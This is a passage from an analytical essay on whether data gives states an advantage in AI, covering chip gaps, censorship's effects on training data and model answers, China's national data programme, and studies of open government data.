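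Kaplan also shows why the amount of pretraining text is a poor guide to the finished model. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Test settings differed between models, so small differences mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is harder to dismiss. It suggests that much recent progress came from the later stages of training.

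Advances in algorithms and data overlap, so the importance of algorithms doesn't make data unimportant. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts better filtering of training data as software progress, alongside changes to model design. Similarly, a new practice environment is both a source of data and part of a training method.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better model designs. They took one publicly known model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. They then measured how much less computing a newer combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the requirement by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a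 factor of 3.7.

The improvement came from collecting more of the public web and choosing pages more carefully. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. By 2025, developers were training separate models to predict which pages would be useful. Anyone with the skill and the computers could do the same, so the result does not favour a state with a large archive.

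Patel and Han also used at most 10¹⁹ operations for each model, about a ten-millionth of the level Kaplan mentions. They warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poor material, and that better designs also made very large training runs possible. Their figures show that data can be a major source of progress, but not how much frontier progress came from it.

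#### The gap in chips

The United States has a much clearer lead in computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI sites had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the site's computers could use, then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were there.

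Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for such comparisons. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The true figure for Horinger could reasonably be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

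A comparison of the largest sites doesn't measure all of a country's computing capacity. Horinger appears big enough for a frontier pretraining run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 81,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. DeepSeek's larger model probably needed far less, about 10²⁵ operations. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the 49 billion parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens and by six.

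The shortage is more likely to limit experiments, reinforcement learning and service to customers, which all need processors at the same time. Developers test many ideas on smaller models before a final run, and most of the ideas fail. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though most of his company's models needed less of it than outsiders had thought. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it may later fall behind in algorithms too.

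Chinese developers are adding computing capacity. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned site with more and newer chips than Horinger. But Huawei has trouble getting enough of the fast memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and its lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

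### What the gap between the countries can show

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones. Pierson and Wang wrote in August that Chinese models performed nearly as well as more expensive American ones. A year earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had come fifth overall, and first among open models, in an online ranking based on users' votes. American developers have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between public models probably understates their lead.

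Expressing the lag in months makes it look more exact than it is. The usual method is to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. On the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December. A Chinese model that scored 150 that December would have counted as four months behind. But the margin of error for GPT-5.2 ran from about 149 to 157, so the Chinese model might have been level with it or considerably further behind.

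Even an exact figure would not be enough to work out how much data contributed. Suppose American developers had ten times as much computing power as Chinese developers, but Chinese developers had data so good that they needed only a third as much computing for the same result. The Americans would still have an effective lead of about 3.3 times. They would have the same lead if the data were equally good and they had 3.3 times as much computing power, or if Chinese data were half as useful and they had only 1.7 times as much. Chinese developers could therefore lag despite having better data, and a Chinese lead would not prove that their data was better.

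Developers also differ in money and talent. An American developer can pay experts millions of dollars for examples that an independent Chinese company can't afford. It can also offer researchers more processors, which may attract better researchers. But distillation and open models let a developer benefit from data it never had, so the gap in capability is smaller than you would expect from the difference in inputs.

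Patel and Han's design would give a better answer. A developer with access to court, hospital or factory records could train the same model twice with the same amount of computing, once with the records and once with ordinary public text in their place, and compare the results on general tests. A small trial would be cheap, and a clear gain on tasks unrelated to the records would be the first direct evidence for the frontier claim. The developer would then have to repeat the trial with larger models, because the advantage may disappear in models trained on trillions of tokens of other text.

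## How censorship and fear change the data

In a repressive state, people hide unpopular opinions, officials adjust figures that could harm their careers, and censors delete posts that a model would need to learn from. Even if the government gave developers all its records, they would still lack what people had kept to themselves. How much this matters for AI depends on what the data are about.

### Faces and opinions

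Repression does little harm to street video as training data, which helps to explain why Chinese facial recognition did well under a government that tightly controls speech. A commuter who hates the government is as easy to recognise as one who supports it. Fear doesn't change how head angle and lighting affect an image, and labelling two images as the same person doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Some people cover their faces or avoid cameras, but most still have to go to work, so cameras still record them.

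Censorship and fear distort social media posts much more because people choose what to write. Some users keep quiet about politics, and others express support they don't feel, which political scientists call preference falsification. A model trained on their posts learns what people consider safe to say. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, which reports an experiment in Kazakhstan, provides evidence that monitoring discourages political speech, particularly among well-informed people. If street cameras have a similar effect, installing more of them improves a city's data on faces but makes its data on opinions less accurate.

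Records of behaviour can also mislead, including in democracies. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes a test of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave it 2010 drug arrest data from Oakland, California, and had it predict where people would use drugs in 2011. The program picked out a mostly Black, working-class neighbourhood, but a survey found drug use all over the city. The arrest data showed where police had looked for drugs rather than where people used them.

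### What officials report

Official statistics have a similar weakness when accurate figures could hurt the people who compile them. Suppose local officials win promotion by reporting few factory accidents. If they leave out a fifth of all accidents at random, a model can still learn which machines are the most dangerous, but if they leave out only accidents at the largest local employer, the model learns that that employer's machines are safe. More reports from the same officials would not correct the error, because they would have the same gap.

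The political scientist Henry Farrell and two colleagues argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that machine learning can't solve this problem, because its causes are political. They added that errors tend to grow in autocracies, where few people can openly criticise a faulty system. Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) calls these arguments "plausibility claims". They are plausible, but the damage must vary a lot between records. A hospital has little reason to falsify a routine blood test, but more reason to falsify its count of epidemic deaths.

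### Eddie Yang's censorship experiment

In 1998 Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which repression makes a ruler less secure by hiding discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the idea with a formal model in which heavy repression leaves both the ruler and the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, asked whether the same lack of information affects AI. (He is not David Yang, the economist who co-wrote the police contract studies.) The resulting article, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, appeared in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2026. Farrell and Pluralistic describe the experiment as it stood in a 2023 draft.

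Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. The posts dated from the start of the Covid pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it, so Yang treated them as a fairly open record of public opinion. Yang also obtained a censorship model from a Chinese social media company and used its scores of each post's political sensitivity as the correct answers.

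Yang then simulated different levels of repression by changing the data as if users had withheld or falsified sensitive opinions. The more repression there was in the training data, the less accurately AI identified posts to censor. Accuracy fell further in a simulated crisis, when a government would most need the system. Users stopped hiding their views, so their posts were unlike those in the training data.

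Adding more posts from the same repressed source brought negligible gains. To see why, suppose a million posts written without fear would include 4,000 political jokes and 6,000 direct complaints. Under repression, the same number of posts might include 2,000 jokes and no complaints. Ten million such posts would provide 20,000 jokes but still no complaints. When the complaints return in a crisis, the model will have had none to train on. In the power law for data, their absence raises E, the error that more data can't remove.

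Posts by Chinese users on Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, helped more. When Yang added them, accuracy improved significantly, but according to Pluralistic, it remained far below that of a model trained on data without self-censorship or falsification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests this is because political discussion inside China often differs sharply in language and style from discussion on Western platforms.

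The experiment is good evidence that repression can damage a censor's AI, but weaker evidence of how much it does in practice. Yang simulated the self-censorship instead of observing it. Weibo users had also lived with censorship for years before the pandemic, so fear had already affected even the original posts, and the experiment may understate the full damage. The company's model also supplied the answers treated as correct, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model, even where its own training data had left it with blind spots.

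#### Labels from the censors

Censorship also creates useful data. Each deletion labels a post as unacceptable, and the platform can keep the post for training after the public can no longer see it. Outsiders can collect some of these labels too. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) describes Weiboscope, a project that gathered more than 111 million Weibo posts in 2012 and repeatedly checked which had disappeared. *How Automated Censorship Works in China* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) studies a system that a leading Chinese internet company developed and sold. Such companies have an unusually good supply of examples for routine censorship, but deletions provide no labels for what people were too afraid to post.

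Large language models probably weaken the limit that Yang found. A general model has learned from open criticism of many governments, so as a censor it should recognise a direct complaint even if Weibo contains none. It would still have difficulty recognising a newly invented joke. ASPI's *The Party’s AI* (2025) reports that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models to automate censorship, and TechCrunch reported in 2025 on a leaked dataset for training a model to do so.

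Even with a better model, officials would have to choose the score above which the system deletes a post. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a low threshold causes a backlash by punishing harmless behaviour, while a high one misses real threats. It describes China as alternating between tightening and sudden loosening.

### State media in the training data

Foreign text can help Chinese censors, and Chinese censorship also affects foreign models. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes this as a two-way flow of data between autocracies and democracies. For example, China blocks Wikipedia and has a government-backed alternative, Baidu Baike. According to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024), Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia.

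In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for official text in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64 per cent) shared long passages with those articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

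The official text was concentrated in documents about politics. Between 3 and 24 per cent of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions matched it, while documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

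The researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, extra training on Chinese documents to see how state-scripted text would change its answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy, while a version trained on ordinary Chinese web text still answered that it was.

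Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a closed commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked such models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. The difference was greater for larger models. When an AI judged the answers, the figure was 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus.

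The team found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Where the media were less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. People in those countries may write more positively for other reasons, and the researchers accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. The Llama experiment strengthens their explanation because they controlled the text used to train the model.

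Small languages are more exposed because they have less independent text to balance the official version. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compiled 118 million state media articles and found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data for Uyghur. Developers can filter out some of this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model, reports filtering Russian text on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views. But filtering can't restore what censors deleted or what people never wrote.

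These studies measure the political opinions that models express. They don't show that state media make a model worse at mathematics or programming. American models were also trained on this material, so it doesn't put Chinese developers at a particular disadvantage.

### Refusals and false answers

A more direct reason Chinese chatbots avoid political topics is that the law requires it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch.

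In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, on topics including protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

| Model | Country of developer | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
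| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | United States | 0% |

If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. They refused less often in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were also trained on Chinese web pages, and they never refused. On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove regulation caused the refusals, but deliberate compliance by the companies explains the results better than bad data does.

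The evidence on accuracy is less clear. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were both at 8.3 per cent, within the foreign range. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because the model refused so many questions. In one severe error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

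American models can be cautious in similar ways. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*, reports on a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The Board asked ten models, nearly all American, to criticise political leaders. They refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries. Two of the American models refused none. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. These refusals look more like a choice about which requests to accept than a lack of knowledge.

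### Did censorship hold back Chinese models?

In a May 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Stephen Roach argued that language models had undermined China's old assumption that abundant data and weak privacy protection would give it a structural advantage in AI. The new models, he said, benefited from the free flow of ideas, which China's leaders restrict. This implied that censorship would hold Chinese developers back.

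Censorship has not kept Chinese AI companies far behind American ones. Pan and Xu describe DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as matching the most advanced American models at a fraction of the cost. In late 2026, Chinese models were only months behind. The approval process did not stop companies from launching products either. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 generative AI services had registered with the regulator by November 2025.

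Roach underestimated how far a developer can separate a model's training data from the answers it is allowed to give. Chinese companies can train models on the foreign web and restrict their answers afterwards. The Interim Measures require training data from "lawful sources", which Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) interprets as excluding anything that Chinese authorities censor. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude a lot of foreign text. But Pan and Xu cite an account of official audits that concentrated on how models answer sensitive questions, and those answers are much easier to check than trillions of tokens of training text.

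Regulators pay some attention to training data. After a campaign between April and July 2025, they reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. If they required every developer to do the same, the harm to Chinese models could increase.

Much of what makes frontier models valuable also has little to do with politics, such as their ability to write code and prove theorems. Reinforcement learning on these tasks rewards programs that pass their tests and proofs that are correct, so censorship hardly affects it. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an early assessment, found the leading Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

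So far, most of the measured damage is confined to political topics, but some technical questions are also political. Officials may have altered the figures on local government debt, youth unemployment or the handling of an epidemic, and censors may have removed the articles that challenged them. A Chinese model could do very well on mathematics and programming tests and still give poor advice on such subjects.

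The overall gap between Chinese and American models can't show how much censorship and fear harm Chinese models, because Chinese developers also have fewer chips. Roach's dilemma is most serious for a government that wants to use AI to learn what its own citizens think. A model can learn from foreign text how people express discontent, but not how many people in a particular Chinese city feel it.

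## China's programme to supply training data

The Chinese state is trying to create a supply of many kinds of data that any developer could use, unlike police footage, which a company can get only by winning a police contract. The National Data Administration, a central government agency that opened in October 2023, leads this effort. It writes the rules and coordinates data sharing, but ministries, city departments, hospitals and state-owned companies still hold the records.

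| Channel | Who supplies the data | Who may use them | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data platforms | City and provincial departments | The public, including companies | Free download |
| Authorised operation | Departments, through a company the government has authorised | That company and its customers | Set by the authorisation and the operator |
| Data exchanges | Holders with the right to trade their data | Buyers | A price for a package, subscription or custom order |
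| Annotation cities | Clients bring data and local firms label them | The client, and others if the client shares the result | Commercial contract |
| Industry datasets | Large firms and their suppliers, research institutes, departments | Members of the group, and sometimes the whole industry | Sharing, barter or payment |

### Open platforms, operators and exchanges

Open data platforms are websites where governments publish records for anyone to download. Shanghai launched China's first in 2012, and by July 2024 there were 243 provincial and city platforms, according to *Public Data Opening and Firms' Digital Technology Innovation* (Zheng, He and Chen, 2025). The platform in Jinan, an eastern provincial capital, lists 2.58 billion records under 19 headings, including weather, transport and market supervision.

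Much of this material is hard to use. Zheng Lei, who directs a digital governance laboratory at Fudan University, told the People's Daily (2026) that some open data are of poor quality and that the rules for accessing them are incomplete. Liu (2026) adds in *Who gets connected?* that platforms differ in how often they update their files, what they let users download and whether software can query them directly. The platforms are also meant to leave out anything that affects national security or privacy, including identifiable street video and patient records, which are among the official data most useful for AI.

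Authorised operation is meant for records that a government won't publish. It lets a chosen company process them and sell the resulting products. A policy from December 2022 separates the rights to hold data, to process and use them, and to sell products made from them. A hospital could therefore keep its records while an operator trains a diagnostic model on them and sells access to it.

At least nine provinces and province-level cities have set up state-owned data companies. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reports that Shanghai's company has registered capital of 5 billion yuan and Fujian's has 10 billion. A national company, China National Data Group, followed in October 2026. It belongs to the central government, three telecoms operators, two electricity grid companies and the authorities of Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, according to China Daily's *New data group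 to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Its general manager was previously a deputy head of the National Data Administration.

The group plans to test authorised operation in Xiong'an, whose computing centre has collected more than 40 billion records (China National Radio, 2026). But Xiong'an is an unusually easy place to start, because its planners used common data standards from the beginning. Older cities have to reconcile systems that different departments bought at different times, so success in Xiong'an would not show that the arrangement can work elsewhere.

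Beijing and Shanghai each opened a data exchange, a marketplace for data, in 2021. Selling data is difficult because a buyer can't judge a dataset without trying it, and a buyer who has tried it may already have a copy. One solution is to sell answers to queries instead of files. That works for a bank checking a borrower, but a developer training a model needs to use the whole dataset, so the seller would need to provide a secure place to train the model.

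### The plan of June 2026

On 8 June 2026 the National Data Administration published a plan for industry-specific datasets. Chinese state television called it the first systematic national plan for using data to support AI. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) presents the plan as a response to a worldwide shortage of training data.

The National Data Administration's plan defines a high-quality industry dataset as one that developers can use directly to train AI models and that improves the models' performance. The plan covers 19 established fields, including manufacturing, health care and public security, and five newer ones, including robotics and self-driving cars. For robots, the agency wants recordings of real machines sensing their surroundings, moving, and handling objects, with simulated data to fill the gaps.

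Much of the supply is supposed to come from companies. A large manufacturer would lead a group of suppliers that pool their data and then offer the results to smaller firms. For example, a carmaker and its suppliers could combine their records of faulty parts to train an inspection system. But the suppliers have good reason to refuse, because the carmaker could use the same records to demand lower prices.

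The plan also encourages holders to trade datasets on exchanges, swap them for models or other data, and use them as security for loans. This could lead companies to offer data they now keep to themselves, but also to package and register records that no developer needs, just to add assets to their books. The agency's goals for the end of 2028 contain no numbers, only "a batch" each of tested datasets, model applications and innovative data companies.

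#### The annotation cities

Seven cities are running pilot programmes for data annotation, the work of labelling examples for training. Wu and Liu (2026), reporting for state television, list them as Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. Under the June plan, more places will run pilots, colleges will add annotation courses, and the government will help leading annotation companies grow.

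Many of these workers may be training for a job that is changing. At a meeting in Xiamen on 10 November 2026, the National Data Administration said that developers used to ask whether data existed, but now ask whether there is enough of the right data and whether it is good (Yicai). It also said that annotation was moving from simple labels to expert work that records a process. For example, where an annotator might once have marked a scan as showing a tumour, a developer may now want a radiologist to explain which features suggested a tumour and what else could have caused them.

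Xu found that Chinese developers were struggling to buy this kind of expert data at home. The June plan proposes a certification system for experts, but certification doesn't free up a radiologist's time. Software will also do more of the routine work, with models adding the first labels and people correcting them.

### What the totals measure

By the end of June 2026 China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets totalling more than 1,565 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The seven annotation cities employed about 140,000 people in this work and had labelled more than 119 petabytes. All these figures come from the National Data Administration.

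The national total is roughly 12,000 times the size of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of text, which would take up about 0.13 petabytes at four bytes each. Most of the national total must therefore be in bulkier forms than text, such as video, images or sensor readings.

The total is less impressive than it looks because video takes up so much space. A camera recording at four megabits a second, an ordinary rate for high-definition video, produces about 16 terabytes a year, while the average dataset in the official count is about 13 terabytes. The national total is equivalent to one year of video from about 99,000 cameras, and Chinese governments bought more than seven times that many in 2014 alone.

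The number of bytes also depends on technical choices that have little to do with what a model can learn. Storing the same video at twice the data rate doubles its size but adds no new events. A hundred thousand hours of recordings of a machine running normally may contain fewer faults than a small file compiled by a repair engineer. The 119 petabytes of labelled data could be long videos with one label each or short videos with a label on every frame.

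The total grew by more than 60 per cent, or roughly 590 petabytes, between the end of March and the end of June. That increase is about five times as much data as the annotation cities had ever labelled. Some of it may be new data, but a rise this fast suggests that organisations were also registering data they already had.

Better measures would be how many developers use a dataset and how much it improves their models. The government is moving toward these measures. The June plan calls for tests that include feedback from models, and in October the agency said it would map what developers need and track the use of datasets that pass a quality test (National Business Daily, 2026).

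### Why agencies keep data to themselves

The Chinese term for records trapped in separate organisations is "data islands", usually translated as data silos. According to Xinhua, the National Data Group exists mainly because data are scattered across departments and industries, barriers stop them from moving, and processing them is expensive. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a study of open data and digital innovation, write that public data lay "asleep" for a time because agencies lacked the will to release them and the arrangements for doing so were slow to develop.

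That reluctance is understandable, because officials take most of the risk of releasing data and get little of the reward. If a health department releases records and someone identifies a patient, the department will probably get the blame, while a start-up that uses the same records to build a successful product keeps the profit. Draft rules that the National Data Administration published on 26 November 2026 address this by proposing a clearer way to decide who is responsible when data change hands (Xinhua's report on the draft).

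Security and privacy law makes agencies more cautious, since they have to keep personal information confidential. It also seems to have changed what governments publish. Yang, Wang and colleagues find in *Government Data Openness, Personal Information Protection, and Enterprise Digital Technology Innovation* that governments changed the types of data they opened after the Personal Information Protection Law took effect, and that open data then did less for firms' innovation.

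Charging for data can also discourage open release. The National Data Administration wants users to pay for datasets and encourages payment in its November draft. Payment gives holders a reason to prepare their data properly, which free release does not. But a city that hopes to earn money through its own data company has less reason to publish its best records for free.

Departments may also compete with each other. A bureau that controls a useful register has influence over the bureaus that need it, and loses that influence once they can get the data without asking. Sharing can also be embarrassing, because another department may notice that the figures don't match its own. These motives are harder to document than legal risk, but they would help explain why agencies don't always share data even within the government, where privacy and revenue should matter less.

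The National Data Group could reduce some of these problems by setting common standards and taking on the legal work. It could also become another gatekeeper. Its owners include companies with large stores of their own data, and a business that sells access to data has a reason to limit free alternatives.

### Which models have used the data?

The June plan and the official totals do not name any robotics, medical or manufacturing model trained on these datasets. Zheng, He and Chen describe the clearest named example, a more modest product called JiweiGPT, which writes marketing copy and generates images and video. The Beijing company that makes it trained it on material from the city's open data platform, including technology industry data, government policies and investment records. The example comes from the platform's own website and shows that a company used open data, but not that the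 data improved the product.

Zheng and colleagues also write that Baidu developed self-driving technology by training on Beijing's public data on traffic, road conditions and accidents. They give no source for this, and such data could not have been enough on its own. Accident records might show which junctions are dangerous, but a car also has to learn to interpret what its sensors detect.

In health care, the available examples are at an early stage or serve another field. One company in Xiong'an told China National Radio that it had begun exploratory work on storing medical data and on a secure system for sharing them. A bank in Zhejiang province used records from the health insurance and drug regulation authorities, among others, to build a payment service with facial recognition, but the purpose was credit rather than health care.

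The case for industrial data rests on their potential. Detailed factory records might pass most of the four-part test for a lasting edge, but manufacturers own most of them. The government can help by setting standards and bringing firms together, but this does not give it a valuable archive of its own. In robotics, private developers are already recording their own data on a large scale, so a state programme would have to offer more varied or much cheaper data.

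### Do open platforms help firms innovate?

Chinese cities opened their data platforms in different years, and many economists have used those dates to estimate the effects. The usual method compares how much firms' innovation changed after their city opened a platform with the change over the same period at firms in cities without one. Zheng, He and Chen's version is:

ln(1 + patents_it) = β Open_jt + controls + α_t + γ_i + ε_it

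The left-hand side is based on the number of digital technology patents that firm i applied for in year t. Open_jt is 1 once the firm's city j has a platform and 0 before. The terms α_t, γ_i and ε_it have the same roles as in the police contract study. The controls include the firm's size and age and the city's GDP per person.

The sample contains 17,123 yearly observations of listed companies from 2010 to 2021. The table shows β for the whole sample and for some subgroups.

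| Firms or patents | Estimate of β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, all digital patents | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| Invention patents only | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Utility models, a lesser kind of patent | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Cities with better broadband | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| Cities with worse broadband | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Private and other non-state firms | 0.076 | 0.033 |
| State-owned firms | 0.053 | 0.041 |

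The main estimate is a rise of about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 11 per cent. The effect is small in practice. For a firm with about 2.2 digital patent applications a year, which corresponds to the average of the logged outcome, it would mean one extra application roughly every five years. The patents also cover the whole digital economy, so the study can't show how much of the gain, if any, was in AI.

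Liu looked at patents that organisations in different Chinese cities applied for together. Between 2010 and 2023, launching an open data platform raised a city's joint applications by 0.169 log points, or about 18 per cent. The effect was larger in cities that had previously worked with few others. Liu's explanation is that official records help outsiders find and check possible partners in places they don't know. If so, open data can encourage innovation without anyone training a model on it.

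### The head start of richer cities

In all of these studies, cities chose when to open a platform, which weakens the findings. Richer cities with better digital services had more data to publish and more staff to publish it, and their firms might have filed more patents anyway. Zheng, He and Chen acknowledge that the launches were not strictly a natural experiment.

Firms in the two groups of cities showed no significant difference in trend before the launches, and the result holds after controlling for national broadband, big data and smart city programmes. These checks make a large bias less likely. But the main effect is only about twice its standard error, so even a small difference in growth between the groups could account for much of it.

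Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The researchers match firms in cities with platforms to firms elsewhere with similar characteristics, but the concern is about the cities, not the firms. They also find that the effect disappears when they assign launch dates to cities at random. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the real launch dates could still coincide with other local improvements.

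The paper's instrumental variable is each city's postal and telephone business in 1984, combined with later national growth in that business. The paper assumes this affects patents only by making a city more likely to open a platform. But it also argues that early communications shaped a city's digital infrastructure and policies, which could easily help firms innovate with or without a platform.

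Comparisons between groups of cities are also inconclusive. Ma and Cui (2024) study city-level innovation and find larger effects in eastern, higher-ranking cities with more developed data industries. Perhaps only those cities can make good use of open data, or perhaps they were already growing faster. Zheng, He and Chen find a significant effect only where broadband is better, but the difference between their estimates for better and worse broadband is 0.081, with a standard error of about 0.054 if the estimates are independent, so it could be due to chance.

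Other studies contradict each other on similar points. Li, Wang and Zhang find a stronger effect where government support for the digital economy is weaker, while *Unlocking Data Dividends* (Huang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) finds a stronger effect where support is greater. Huang and colleagues also find that only high-quality data have an effect, whereas Li and colleagues find no clear role for data quality so far. Liu finds a larger effect in poorly connected cities, which is evidence against the idea that only leading cities gain, but the difference may partly reflect those cities' low starting point.

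The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing companies whose chairman or general manager has worked in government with other companies. Zheng, He and Chen reason that the first group can already get official data through personal contacts, so it should gain less from a public website. The estimated effect is close to zero for that group and about 0.083 for the rest. A general boom in a city should help both groups, so the difference supports the view that access to information matters. The two groups may still differ in other ways, such as how quickly they respond to new opportunities.

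Researchers could improve on this by comparing firms in the same city and year that differ in how much they need official data. That would remove the effects of anything the city did for all its firms. Records of who downloaded which files would help even more, because firms anywhere in China can use Shanghai's data, and some firms in Shanghai never do. Liu had no such records and says the study can't establish that using the platforms caused the increase.

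## Government data in democracies

Elected governments also hold large archives, and some of the best evidence on how public data affect industry comes from the United States. Two studies, one of satellite maps and one of the human genome, make it easier to separate the effect of data from other factors than the Chinese contract records do. Neither study is about AI, but both show that the effect of data on industry depends heavily on who may use them.

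### Satellite maps and gold

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, and the US government sold its images cheaply to anyone. Gold companies could use them to look for faults and other promising geology over a wide area before paying for work on the ground.

Landsat's early coverage had gaps because equipment failed and clouds hid the land. *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015) used these gaps to compare regions Landsat had mapped with regions it had not yet mapped. Clouds on the day a satellite passes have little to do with how much gold is underground, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Companies were almost twice as likely to report a new gold deposit in a region after Landsat had mapped it.

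Newcomers gained the most proportionally, with their share of discoveries rising from about 10 to 25 per cent. If total discoveries doubled from 100 to 200, newcomers' discoveries would have risen from 10 to 50 and those of established companies from 90 to 150, so newcomers did not simply take discoveries from their rivals. Small mining companies, unlike large ones, had often been unable to pay for their own aerial surveys.

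Nagaraj also found larger gains in regions with strong local institutions, perhaps because a map is worth more to a company that expects to keep what it finds. However, the doubling may overstate the worldwide gain. If companies moved their exploration budgets from unmapped regions to mapped ones, part of the measured gain would be the unmapped regions' loss.

### A private copy of the genome

Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a company called Celera were racing to sequence the human genome. The public project released its results for anyone to use, while Celera charged for commercial use of its data and restricted what users could do with them. Celera could restrict its data on the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced those genes again and made the results free.

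Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured later research and product development by counting the scientific papers and diagnostic tests based on each gene. Celera's restrictions reduced both by about 20 to 30 per cent. The gap persisted after the genes became free, possibly because scientists prefer to work on genes that others have already studied.

The public project might have sequenced the most promising genes first, in which case Celera's genes would have received less work even without the restrictions. Williams therefore also followed the same genes as they moved from Celera's control into the public domain, and again found that the restrictions had reduced work on them.

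Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found, however, that patents on human genes had, on average, little effect on follow-on research. A government that withholds an archive is closer to Celera, which restricted access to the data themselves, than to a patent owner, who must publish the invention.

### Open access and exclusive access

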